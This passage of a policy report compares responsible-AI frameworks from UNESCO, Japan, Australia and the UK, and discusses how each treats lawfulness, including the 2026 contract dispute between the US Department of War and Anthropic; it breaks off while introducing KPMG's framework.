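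UNESCO lists few remedies under responsibility and accountability. It puts the remedy for discrimination under fairness, and the chance to ask a member of staff to review and correct a decision under transparency. Wider duties to investigate and redress harm are in the policy area on governance. An organisation could therefore do everything listed under responsibility and accountability and still offer nothing to the people it had harmed.

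"Proportionality and do no harm" is another awkward pair. A harmless system can still be unnecessary, so the UN drafters would have had good reason to list the two separately. The heading also doesn't show that this principle includes one of UNESCO's firmest rules, that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

### From principles to assessments

On 13 December 2022, in Prague, UNESCO launched its two main tools for putting the Recommendation into practice. The Readiness Assessment Methodology is for assessing countries, and the Ethical Impact Assessment is for assessing AI systems.

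For the readiness assessment, UNESCO's staff, guided by an expert group, broke the Recommendation's broad conditions down into more concrete indicators. The *Readiness assessment methodology* sorts these indicators under five headings (legal and regulatory, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technological and infrastructural) rather than under the ten principles. A country can learn from its report that it lacks a data protection law, but it does not get a grade for transparency or fairness.

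Chile's government worked on its assessment with UNESCO and a consultancy for about a year. According to Indice Latam, the final report advised Chile to prioritise laws on data protection and cybersecurity, write AI strategies for municipalities, plan retraining for workers and create a specialised body to oversee AI policy. These recommendations are far more specific than the ten principles. The report did identify gaps, although a government that helps to assess itself may get a gentler report.

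When UNESCO released the Chilean report, it was working with more than fifty countries, and the number has probably grown since. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026) reports that India published its assessment in February 2026 after consulting more than 600 stakeholders. Kazakhstan began one that May, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). These figures count countries that have started or finished an assessment, so they don't show how many changed a law or cancelled a project because of it.

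The impact assessment is closer to the principles. Under the Recommendation, it should identify a system's benefits and risks, especially for human rights, vulnerable people, workers and the environment. Developers should test systems that may threaten human rights before release, in real-world conditions if necessary. Governments should require public authorities in particular to follow a set procedure, with outside review and, where appropriate, published results.

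### Whether the lists can decide a case

Lists like these are often criticized as too general to settle hard cases. Suppose a hospital has to choose between two systems for deciding which patients doctors see first. One makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but nobody can explain its individual decisions, while the other is less accurate but easier to explain. Under UNESCO's list, safety favors the first system and explainability favors the second. The hospital may balance the two, but the list doesn't specify how much weight either should get. Montréal's list provides slightly more guidance, because under it, decisions that affect a person's life should always be justifiable to that person. But its first principle is well-being, which favors the less explainable system because that system would do more for patients' health.

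The objection doesn't apply to every clause. The Montréal Declaration reserves the decision to kill for humans, without exception, and UNESCO's rule against social scoring would settle most cases it covers. The lists are weakest when two values conflict, which is when an organisation is most likely to need advice.

UNESCO acknowledges such conflicts and says they must be assessed in context, guided by proportionality and human rights. In a flyer on the Recommendation, UNESCO says it offers its two tools because it is impossible to codify every aspect of AI. In a brochure, it adds that the policy areas make the text "exceptionally applicable". Both claims have some merit. No list could anticipate every hospital's choice, and the policy areas do contain concrete instructions, including one that applies here, that humans should always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment.

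But an assessment leaves the hard decision to whoever carries it out. Two honest assessors could weigh safety and explainability differently and recommend different systems, and both could cite the Recommendation. The process does provide a record of the reasons, which patients or regulators can challenge if the hospital publishes it.

That depends on organisations doing the assessments and disclosing them. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance* summarises a study by the two organisations, which found that few companies report doing such assessments. Most focus on privacy and compliance risks. More companies may assess their systems without publishing anything, but outsiders cannot check those assessments.

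Governments could make the assessments compulsory. When the member states adopted the Recommendation, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's head, said that they were responsible for applying it and that UNESCO would ask them for regular reports, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. A speaker quoted by Innovating Canada said that a framework for guiding choices about AI is important, but that it must evolve with binding norms, such as legislation, and possible sanctions for those who break them.

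## Government lists for business in Japan and Australia

In 2024 the governments of Japan and Australia each gave companies a voluntary list of ten dimensions. Most of Japan's are qualities, such as safety and fairness, while Australia's are processes, such as testing and record keeping. Just over a year later, Australia cut its list to six and published a table matching the old requirements to the new ones.

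### Japan's ten common guiding principles

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry merged three earlier sets of guidelines into the *AI Guidelines for Business* in April 2024 and have revised the document each March since. Version 1.2 (2026) was still the latest in August 2026, according to *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter on Japanese AI law from the law firm One Asia Lawyers.

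The ministries chose voluntary guidance because legislation lags behind the technology and detailed rules might hold back innovation. Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but it contains no penalties, and One Asia Lawyers count only one of its 28 articles as really addressed to companies. Companies still have to turn to the guidelines for practical instructions.

The guidelines have three layers. Three basic philosophies (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) cover the "why", ten "common guiding principles" cover the "what", and an appendix covers the "how". The ten principles are the framework's dimensions:

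| Dimension | What it asks of companies | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | Respect human rights and dignity, avoid manipulation, counter disinformation, make AI accessible, examine environmental impact | By each company |
| Safety | Ensure accurate and robust output, keep systems under human control, use suitable training data | By each company |
| Fairness | Try to eliminate unfair and harmful bias, and consider human intervention in decisions | By each company |
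| Privacy protection | Follow privacy law and publish a privacy policy | By each company |
| Ensuring security | Prevent tampering and keep up with new kinds of attack | By each company |
| Transparency | Keep logs, inform the people concerned, explain how systems work | By each company |
| Accountability | Make data and decisions traceable, appoint a responsible person, divide responsibilities by contract, keep documents | By each company |
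| Education and literacy | Train staff and help others to understand AI | With society |
| Ensuring fair competition | Maintain a fair competitive environment around AI | With society |
| Innovation | Promote open innovation and make systems work together | With society |

Reliability, meaning sufficiently accurate output, comes under safety, and explainability comes under transparency. The ministries put lawfulness in the introduction to the list rather than giving it its own entry, so obeying the constitution and the laws on intellectual property, personal data and particular industries is a condition of all ten.

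The human-centric entry is the hardest to assess as a single category because it covers brain implants, election material, disinformation, accessibility for vulnerable people and the environmental impact of large models. A company could be excellent on accessibility and careless about disinformation, and a single score would not show either.

### What companies do with society

For the last three dimensions, the ministries expect companies to work with governments, municipalities and communities. This makes sense, because no company can create a fair market or a well-informed public by itself. But the ministries also ask much less of companies here. Fair competition gets one sentence and no specific actions, so an assessor would have nothing to check.

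The two groups aren't very clearly separated. Education and literacy includes training a company's own staff, which the company can do alone and an assessor can easily verify. Environmental impact is a goal for society in the sense used earlier, but it is in the first group because the ministries placed it under human-centric.

Innovation can also conflict with transparency. Under the innovation entry, companies should share information only as far as this does not hinder their own innovation. A company that wanted to withhold details of a model could cite that clause, although the transparency entry already lets it protect trade secrets.

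### Developers, providers and business users

The ministries define three roles for companies. Developers build AI models and systems, providers put them into products and services, and business users use those products in their work. One company can have several roles. The guidelines do not cover private users or the companies and individuals who supply data.

All three roles share the common duties in the table. The ministries then add twelve duties for developers, eleven for providers and seven for business users. They list none of these additions under the human-centric, literacy or competition dimensions, although a few also serve the human-centric one. Only developers get an extra duty on innovation.

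Suppose an employer uses a CV-screening product that a software company has built on another firm's model. Under the fairness principle, the model's developer should train it on representative data and check for unfair bias. The software company should regularly evaluate the inputs, the outputs and the reasons for decisions, and press the developer to look again if it finds bias. The employer should watch for bias in what it enters and take responsibility for deciding whether to use the results. It should also tell applicants about the AI, have a person make a reasonable judgement, and explain its decision if an applicant asks.

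This division gives a company duties of its own even when it buys a finished product. That is a good answer to the attitude in the Stanford and Accenture survey, where most companies left the risks of generative AI to its developers.

However, the roles are getting harder to separate. The ministries' *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), a set of slides on the latest revision, records advisers' doubts about whether the three categories still match reality. They also raised AI agents, physical AI such as robots, and the growing length of the text, which is a problem for small businesses and local authorities. Version 1.2 defines AI agents and physical AI and warns that roles may shift, but it keeps the three categories. A footnote covers the common case of providers and business users who adjust or retrain a model, saying that they should also make efforts to ensure safety.

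### Overlap within Japan's list

The ministries label most of the role-specific duties with the dimensions they serve, and many duties have more than one label. The developer's duty to collect training data properly counts towards safety, privacy and security. It appears in full under safety, and the privacy row of the ministries' table marks it as a repeat. The employer's duty to notify applicants is labelled human-centric, transparency and accountability.

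The ministries tried to separate transparency from accountability. They use "transparency" for disclosing information, and "accountability" for taking actual and legal responsibility and creating the conditions for it. But under accountability, they also tell companies to explain regularly how they follow the other principles, which is a form of disclosure.

They also acknowledge that too much attention to accuracy can harm privacy or fairness, and that too much attention to privacy can harm transparency. They advise developers to settle such cases by considering business risks and social impacts. This gives a company a lot of freedom, since its own commercial interests are part of the test.

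Companies in Japan also have a second list to follow, the twelve principles of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. Most of these principles are actions, such as reporting incidents and investing in security. This list is closer in form to Australia's than the first one is. Developers of advanced systems can report publicly on how they follow the related code of conduct, and 25 organisations, including nine Japanese companies, had done so by March 2026.

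### Australia's ten guardrails

The National AI Centre, a government body that helps Australian businesses adopt AI, published its standard on 5 September 2024. It wrote the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) mainly for deployers, the organisations that use AI to provide a product or service. The first nine entries matched rules that the government was proposing to make mandatory. The centre calls the entries guardrails, and the National AI Centre's *The 10 guardrails* sets them out in full. In shortened form, they are:

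1. Set up an accountability process, including governance, staff capability and a strategy for complying with regulation.
2. Set up a process to identify and reduce risks.
3. Protect AI systems and manage the quality and origin of data.
4. Test systems before use and monitor them afterwards.
5. Enable human control or intervention.
6. Tell end users about AI decisions, interactions and content.
7. Give affected people a way to challenge the use of AI or its results.
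8. Share information with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that let third parties assess compliance.
10. Engage stakeholders, with a focus on safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

Each guardrail is an action for an organisation to take. None requires a system to be reliable or fair, although the last one names fairness as a concern. Lawfulness is also treated as a process, since guardrail 1 includes a strategy for compliance.

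The difference is clearest in testing. Under Australia's guardrail 4, the organisation writes acceptance criteria that address the harms it has identified, sets the pass mark, tests the system against them, and gets the accountable person to authorise the system's use. An auditor could confirm all of this from documents, without running the system. To check Japan's safety dimension, the auditor would have to find out whether the system's output was accurate enough.

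Australia lists the qualities separately, in its eight AI Ethics Principles, which include fairness, reliability and safety, and accountability. The centre tagged the sections of each guardrail with the principles they support, and the tags show the same overlap. At least six of the ten guardrails have the tag for transparency and explainability, and the testing guardrail has tags for six of the eight principles.

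Fairness is not among those six, although the text of guardrail 4 gives it as an example of what the acceptance criteria should cover. A company that searched by tag for fairness would miss the tests that might reveal discrimination.

### From ten guardrails to six practices

On 21 October 2025 the centre published a successor, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025). The centre describes it as an update and has left the old standard online, while Allens' *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025), a law firm's guide, treats it as a replacement. The six entries, which the centre calls practices, are:

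1. Decide who is accountable.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly.
3. Measure and manage risks.
4. Share essential information.
5. Test and monitor.
6. Maintain human control.

The centre had two main reasons for the change. Companies already advanced in using AI valued the old standard, but most of the industry, especially smaller firms, wanted something simpler and easier to act on. The centre had also promised to extend the standard to developers. It therefore condensed the guardrails, removed what it considered redundant language and marked some actions as applying only to developers. A short version covers the basics for small businesses and charities, and a longer one gives specialists more detail.

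The centre also cited the Responsible AI Index, an August 2025 survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had implemented the relevant practices. Confidence had fallen among organisations with 20 to 99 employees. These results are a reason to help smaller firms, but they don't show that a shorter list will close the gap. A company may lack the staff or money to implement the practices, however the guidance is written.

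The longer version of the new guidance has 74 numbered actions, down from 116 in the old standard, but many of the 74 have several lettered parts, and some are new duties for developers.

The official Australian crosswalk matches these actions one by one. Japan's AI Safety Institute has made a different kind of crosswalk, between the Japanese guidelines and a US framework. The table below condenses the Australian crosswalk and omits one reference that looks like a misprint.

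| Guardrail of 2024 | Main practice in 2025 | Smaller parts moved to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability process | Decide who is accountable | Understand impacts; maintain human control |
| 2. Risk management | Measure and manage risks | Understand impacts; share essential information |
| 3. Data and security | Test and monitor | Measure and manage risks |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test and monitor | Decide who is accountable; understand impacts; share essential information |
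| 5. Human control | Decide who is accountable | Test and monitor |
| 6. Informing end users | Share essential information | Measure and manage risks |
| 7. Challenges by affected people | Understand impacts | Decide who is accountable; share essential information |
| 8. Supply chain information | Share essential information | Decide who is accountable |
| 9. Records | Share essential information | Every other practice except understand impacts |
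| 10. Stakeholders | Understand impacts | Measure and manage risks; share essential information; test and monitor |

The centre split every guardrail between at least two practices rather than just combining neighbouring entries. The biggest merger reduced eleven old actions, from five guardrails, to a single clause on naming the people accountable for policies, systems, testing, suppliers and complaints. The centre was right that these actions were redundant, because the old standard kept repeating the instruction to put someone in charge.

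Privacy and cybersecurity now come under "test and monitor", where a privacy officer might not think to look. In the crosswalk, the old human control guardrail goes to the first practice, because most of it was about appointing and training people. None of it goes to "maintain human control", which is largely new material, including mechanisms for developers to build in and a plan for shutting a system down.

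The centre says it has integrated all the old practices, but this is only roughly true. For two old actions, the crosswalk refers readers to a section of the introduction on documentation and record keeping, but the published introduction has no such section. One was to control versions of documents, and the other included keeping monitoring logs that an auditor could check.

Some technical detail has also gone. The old standard included an instruction to test models on data not used in training, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen. The crosswalk matches this instruction to a general clause on test methods that doesn't mention separate test data. An experienced engineer would separate the data anyway, but a small firm new to AI might not.

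White & Case's *Australia launches new AI guidance*, another law firm's note, suggests that the crosswalk may help companies that built their governance around the guardrails. They should check each reference, though, because the crosswalk seems to follow the numbering of an earlier draft. For example, it pairs the old action on training needs with clause 1.2.1, which covers supply chain responsibilities, when training is in clause 1.3.1. Some of the other clause numbers it cites don't exist.

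### Keeping records under both lists

Japan's list covers record keeping under transparency and accountability rather than as a separate entry. Under transparency, companies should log how a system was trained, its inputs and outputs, and the reasons for its decisions, as far as the volume of data allows. How long they keep the logs should depend on what an investigator would need after an accident and what the company might have to prove in a dispute over damages. Under accountability, companies should make the origin of data traceable and keep documents available for a set period.

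The ministries categorize documentation duties differently depending on role. The developer's duty to document its development process, data and algorithms is under accountability, as is the business user's duty to store the documents it receives. The provider's duty to document the system's architecture and data processing is under transparency, even though the ministries give the same reason for the developer's and provider's duties, to improve traceability and transparency.

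Australia's old standard had a separate guardrail for records, guardrail 9, which looks like a clear improvement but still overlapped with the others because nearly every process produces documents. An organisation had to document its tests under guardrails 4 and 9, its risks under 2 and 9, and its accountable people under 1 and 9. Guardrail 9 mainly required an inventory of all the organisation's AI systems, with eleven kinds of information about each, from the accountable people to test results and review dates.

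The new guidance has no separate entry for records. Half of the guardrail's eight actions are now part of an AI register, which replaces the inventory and appears under "share essential information". Like the inventory, the register covers eleven kinds of information, but a model's origin and updates have replaced technical specifications. Most of the other records are now listed with the work they describe, with risk records under risk management and test records under testing.

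This arrangement is sensible because the people who run the tests are best placed to write them up. But it leaves no obvious place for general rules about records, which may be why the clauses on versions and monitoring logs were omitted.

The two countries' records would also contain different information. If an applicant complained a year after the CV-screening system had rejected them, an Australian employer's register would show who was accountable and how the system had performed in tests. It might not show how the system had handled that application, because neither the old inventory nor the new register includes logs of individual outputs. A Japanese employer and its suppliers would be more likely to have such logs if they had followed the transparency entry.

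### Whether a list of processes overlaps less

A single practice usually fits under fewer categories in a list of processes than in a list of principles. A bias audit could fall under fairness, safety, transparency or accountability in Japan's list, but it clearly falls under testing in Australia's. That makes it easier for a company to assign the work to one team and for an auditor to check whether the team did it.

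The advantage is much smaller for activities that are part of all the others. Every process needs records, trained staff and someone accountable for it. The eleven actions that the centre merged into one clause came from a list that contained only processes. Processes also depend on one another. Under the old standard, a company's risk assessment was supposed to start from the stakeholder assessment in guardrail 10.

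A list of processes also specifies less about the result. If the makers of the CV-screening system set a generous limit on how far its error rates may differ between men and women, it could pass its tests, enter the register and go into use with every step completed. The centre partly guards against this. Each of the six practices has a longer heading, and some of these include the qualities, such as "fair treatment" for understanding impacts and "reliability" for testing. Organisations should also look for unwanted bias and commit to fairness, but they still choose their own acceptance criteria.

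Some subjects are also hard to turn into a company process. Neither the guardrails nor the six practices cover fair competition or innovation, and they mention the environment only in passing. The omission of competition matters little to a company that wants to manage its own systems, especially as Japan's entry on it contains so little.

Japan's list doesn't set a limit on bias either. The ministries accept that some bias is unavoidable and tell companies to judge whether it is acceptable, with human rights and cultural diversity in mind. A company could judge this badly, but because fairness is a separate entry, it has to consider the bias that remains after testing, even when the system has met all its acceptance criteria.

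## The UK AI Playbook and the place of lawfulness

Japan and Australia wrote their lists for companies, while the UK Government (2025) wrote the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government*, published on 10 February 2025, for its own staff. The "you" in its ten principles is a civil servant who buys, builds or uses AI. The second principle is that officials should use AI "lawfully, ethically and responsibly". Other frameworks omit the law or spread it across several entries. This choice has practical consequences. Since January 2026, the US military has wanted its AI suppliers to accept the law as the only limit on how it uses their models.

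### Ten principles for civil servants

The Playbook grew out of a framework for generative AI from January 2024. The new version covers other kinds of AI too, and it builds on five principles for regulators in a government white paper of 2023. The ten principles, which are the framework's dimensions, are:

1. You know what AI is and what its limitations are.
2. You use AI lawfully, ethically and responsibly.
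3. You know how to use AI securely.
4. You have meaningful human control at the right stage: for example, people check high-risk decisions.
5. You understand how to manage the AI life cycle, from choosing a system to closing it down.
6. You use the right tool for the job, which may not be AI.
7. You are open and collaborative.
8. You work with commercial colleagues from the start, so that bought systems meet the same standards as those built in-house.
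9. You have the skills and expertise needed to implement and use AI.
10. You also follow your own organisation's policies, and get its assurance teams to check the project.

Most of these entries describe what officials should know or do, so the list is closer to Australia's than to Japan's. Fairness, privacy and sustainability don't have separate entries and come under the second principle. Testing, the usual way to achieve reliability, comes up under the first, fourth and fifth. Openness towards the public is part of the seventh, and central departments must also publish records of the algorithms they use in making decisions.

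The qualities that other frameworks list appear later in the Playbook, as six ethical "themes":

- safety, including security and robustness
- transparency, including explainability
- fairness and the avoidance of bias
- accountability for a system's effects
- ways to challenge a decision and get a remedy
- benefit to society

An official therefore has two lists to follow. The themes mostly spell out what "ethically and responsibly" means in the second principle.

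The UK Government has kept the Playbook's ten principles but added to them. Its *How-tos and resources* web pages "complement and update" the Playbook, and by July 2026 the government had also put a shortened version of the principles online. The shortened first principle leaves out the claim that AI systems "lack reasoning and contextual awareness", which had dated quickly. The shortened second principle gives three examples of legal issues: data protection, intellectual property and equality.

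### The laws behind the second principle

The second principle in the full Playbook tells officials to get legal and data protection advice early, including during product development, but it names no Act of Parliament. Officials should also plan for ethical concerns, look for bias in the data and in how people will use the system, and use AI only where it is appropriate and proportionate. They must ensure the system has a positive impact on society. The legal wording is oddly weak, since an official's use of AI "must be lawful" but the official only "should" ask a lawyer about it.

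Later chapters cover the laws, and the table summarises the main ones. Its last column, which is not in the Playbook, lists the dimensions each law overlaps with.

| Law | What it can mean for an AI project | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|
| UK General Data Protection Regulation and Data Protection Act 2018 | Have a legal basis for using personal data, and assess the risks first | Privacy |
| Equality Act 2010 and Public Sector Equality Duty | Check the effects on people with different protected characteristics | Fairness |
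| European Convention on Human Rights | Respect private life and freedom of expression | Privacy, among others |
| Public law | Reach decisions rationally and by a fair procedure | Explainability, reliability |
| Procurement Act 2023 | Buy the system through a lawful procedure | None |
| Intellectual property law | Settle who owns the results and who bears the risk of infringement claims | None |
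| Legislation on the decision itself | Check that a machine may make it | Human control, in part |

A single legal duty can involve most of the dimensions in a typical framework. Before an AI project uses personal data, officials need to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people concerned. They record the purpose and legal basis for using the data, those people's views, any harm from bias or inaccuracy, and where humans take part in decisions. The document is evidence of lawfulness, privacy, transparency, fairness, reliability and human control.

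Ethics and law are especially hard to separate for a public body. If nobody can explain how an AI tool reached a decision, a department may struggle to show a court that its procedure was fair. Explainability, which is often just good practice for a company, could decide a case against a ministry. The UK Government therefore expects many of the ethical issues a team finds to be legal issues too.

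### Three treatments of lawfulness

Some frameworks give lawfulness its own entry. An early example is *Executive Order 13960*, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2020. The first of its nine principles required federal agencies to use AI lawfully and in a way that respects the nation's values. According to Access Partnership's *President Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote the Use of Trustworthy AI*, this principle covers privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the order excluded the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

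NATO also put lawfulness first among its six 2021 principles for AI in defence. Members commit to following national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, "as applicable". The qualification is necessary because members have not all joined the same treaties. NATO restated the principles when it revised its AI strategy.

Other frameworks treat legal compliance as a condition of the whole list. Japan's ministries do this in their introduction, and the EU's expert group did it by making "lawful" a component separate from its seven requirements. The US Defense Department took a similar approach when it adopted five AI principles in February 2020, as Stanley-Lockman recounts in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (2021). None of the five is about law, and the department presented them as an addition to its existing duties under the Constitution, federal statutes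 and the law of war.

The third treatment spreads legal duties across other entries. UNESCO includes them under fairness, privacy and responsibility, and the consulting firm KPMG includes them in several of its ten pillars.

The table matches the two American lists and NATO's by content.

| Subject | Executive Order 13960 | US Defense Department, 2020 | NATO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Lawful and respectful of our nation's values | No entry | Lawfulness |
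| Human responsibility | Responsible and traceable; accountable | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability |
| Understanding the system | Understandable; responsible and traceable; transparent | Traceable | Explainability and traceability |
| Working as intended | Purposeful and performance-driven; accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient | Reliable | Reliability |
| Detecting and stopping bad behaviour | Regularly monitored | Governable | Governability |
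| Bias | No entry | Equitable | Bias mitigation |

The US Defense Department's list has an entry for bias but none for law. NATO's list is close to it but adds lawfulness. The US civilian list includes law but has no entry for fairness, so it deals with discrimination mainly through civil rights law.

A framework can also treat lawfulness as both one of its principles and a condition on all of them. NATO lists lawfulness among its principles and adds that they do not supersede members' existing obligations.

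### Overlap in Article 5 of the GDPR

The categories also overlap in binding law. The first principle in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) combines three common dimensions by requiring organisations to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

Lawfulness here mainly means having one of six legal bases, such as the person's consent or a task in the public interest. The UK Government summarises fairness as avoiding uses that are "detrimental, unexpected or misleading", which is a broader requirement than not discriminating. Transparency means being open about what the data is for.

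Suppose a supermarket asks customers for consent to keep their purchase records in case of refunds, then uses the records to train a model that predicts who will fall ill. The supermarket has not been transparent, because it hid the second purpose, and it has been unfair, because customers would not expect this use. If it relies on their consent, it has also acted unlawfully, because consent is valid only when it is specific and informed. By not telling customers about the second purpose, it breaches all three parts of the principle, and probably also the separate principle in Article 5 that limits data to its original purpose.

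The three parts are still different. An employer that announced a plan to post its staff's medical records online would be open about the plan but have no legal basis for it.

This overlap does little harm in the GDPR because regulators don't add up scores. One breach is enough for a finding against the supermarket. Article 83 caps the total fine for linked breaches at the maximum for the most serious one. A company scorecard needs a comparable rule so that one act doesn't lower the supermarket's score three times.

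"Lawfully" also has two meanings here. It can mean only that the processing has a legal basis, or it can also require the processing to be fair and transparent, because Article 5 forbids unfair or secretive processing. The Playbook's summary of data protection law avoids some of this confusion by listing lawfulness, fairness and transparency separately.

### Whether lawfulness needs its own entry

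The main argument for a separate entry for lawfulness is that it makes someone responsible for legal review. If a framework spreads legal duties across other entries, the privacy officer will check data protection and the equality team will check discrimination, but perhaps nobody will check the remaining legal duties.

If an Act of Parliament gives a licensing decision to a particular officer and a department uses an AI model to make it instead, the model's decisions could be invalid because the Act does not allow a machine to make them. This could happen even if the model is accurate, unbiased, secure and well documented, so an assessor who looked only at those qualities would miss the problem. The Playbook warns officials to check for it.

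The argument against a separate entry for lawfulness is that it repeats the others. In the table of UK laws, the first four rows overlap with privacy, fairness, explainability or reliability. A recruitment tool that illegally rejected older applicants would fail on both fairness and lawfulness, though the employer would have only one problem to fix.

Lawfulness is also difficult to score. A system can be more or less reliable, but a company that complies with 80% of the laws that apply to it is breaking the law. Many frameworks also let users balance dimensions against each other, so including lawfulness could wrongly suggest that transparency, for example, can make up for an illegal use.

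These objections apply more to a broad entry than to a narrow one. A narrow entry would name the person responsible for legal review and cover only the laws that no other entry covers. It would be marked pass or fail instead of scored. Data protection and equality law could stay under privacy and fairness. The entry would also need a proper definition, which the AI Index's "lawfulness and compliance" lacked.

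The Playbook's second principle is much broader. It combines law, ethics and responsibility, so a department could get thorough legal advice, neglect environmental impact and still say it is making good progress on the principle.

However a framework treats lawfulness, it still needs the other dimensions, because legal protection has gaps. The UK Government points out that privacy goes further than data protection law. For example, a system might reveal something about a whole group that exposes its members to stigma. The government also warns that the Equality Act can be hard to apply when an algorithm sorts people into abstract groups that don't correspond to age, sex or any other protected characteristic.

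### "Any lawful use" in US defence contracts

The US Defense Department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, now gives lawfulness a much larger role. Secretary Pete Hegseth set out its new AI strategy in a memorandum signed on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). In a passage on "responsible AI", he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The department must use models free from supplier policies that may limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

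Lawfulness is almost the only condition, but the department also wants benchmarks for "objectivity", to exclude models whose "ideological 'tuning'" makes their answers less truthful. This overlaps with the 2020 principle on bias, since both are about skewed output. But Hegseth's stated target was diversity policy and "social ideology", so a supplier might reasonably hesitate to adjust a model that works worse for some groups.

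Hegseth did not repeal or mention the five principles of 2020, and the department can still test its own systems. But he told officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. He also ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive requirements not in statute, and he named testing and certification among the areas where he wanted obstacles removed. The board could therefore waive a reliability test that department policy requires, but not one that Congress has written into law.

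His reason was speed: he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where systems don't fully do what people intend. Defense One (2026) interpreted the contract language as a lower standard, under which AI use must meet only the existing legal rules on the use of force in general.

How much this changes depends on how far the law covers each of the missing dimensions. If a model misidentifies one vehicle in ten, using it to choose targets could well be illegal, because the law of war requires attackers to take precautions to protect civilians. But that law sets no maximum error rate, and using the same model to sort photographs for analysts would probably be legal even if it performed badly. The 2020 principle on reliability covers both uses, since it calls for the department to define each use and test the system for it.

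The new terms also change accountability, because a supplier has no contractual basis for objecting to a use that is legal but unreliable or intrusive. It could still object to an illegal use if it found out about it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, could not directly see how the department used its model.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused the new terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". A test of lawfulness only partly covers these objections, which concern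 reliability and privacy.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. After an early court ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This is a serious argument about accountability, because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary, but neither has much control over a company's usage policy.

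Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) adds the practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military cannot be sure what it will be able to do with a technology if an essential supplier keeps control over some lawful uses.

These arguments are good reasons not to let a company make the final decision. They are weaker reasons for making the law the only limit, because the department could set stricter limits on reliability and surveillance in its own rules and be accountable for them itself.

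The department also feared sabotage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who doubted that Anthropic could be trusted not to disable its software. The district court found that Anthropic has no access to the model once the department has deployed it, and that Anthropic's usage policy is purely contractual. An appeals court later responded that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't keep using old versions indefinitely.

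After the refusal, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results.

On 27 August 2026 the district court set aside one designation and found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But the court said the department is free to choose its suppliers, so the ruling does not require the department to accept any limits beyond those set by law.

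On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It held that the 2018 supply chain law applies regardless of a supplier's motives. In dissent, Judge Henderson wrote that the law was not meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology industry association, also objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a supply chain risk.

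Most responsible AI frameworks treat the law as a minimum. If the appeals ruling stands, a military supplier that insists on more than the law requires could lose much more than one contract.

The ruling may be overturned. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

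The government's civilian buyers have moved in the other direction. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for many federal agencies, proposed a contract clause licensing the use of AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose". The law firm Baker Botts warned that the clause would override suppliers' safety policies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew that licence in its June draft. According to Jenner & Block, another law firm, the agency also removed a ban on systems that refuse requests because of a supplier's own policies. The June draft instead limits the licence to the purposes in each contract, so an agency and a supplier could agree on limits stricter than the law.

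## KPMG's ten pillars and the shorter lists of technology companies

Companies also write responsible AI frameworks. The one from KPMG, an international network of accounting and consulting firms, has ten dimensions. Microsoft's has six and Google's has three. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, publishes one list of eight and another of ten. All of these companies sell AI or advice about it, so their lists have to both guide staff and reassure customers.

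### KPMG's ten pillars

KPMG (2023) published its framework, *The KPMG Trusted AI approach*, in December 2023. It appointed a head of AI around the same time, according to ITPro's *KPMG International appoints AI chief amid AI framework launch*. Part of the new chief's job was to help KPMG's member firms, which had more than 265,000 partners and employees, follow the framework.

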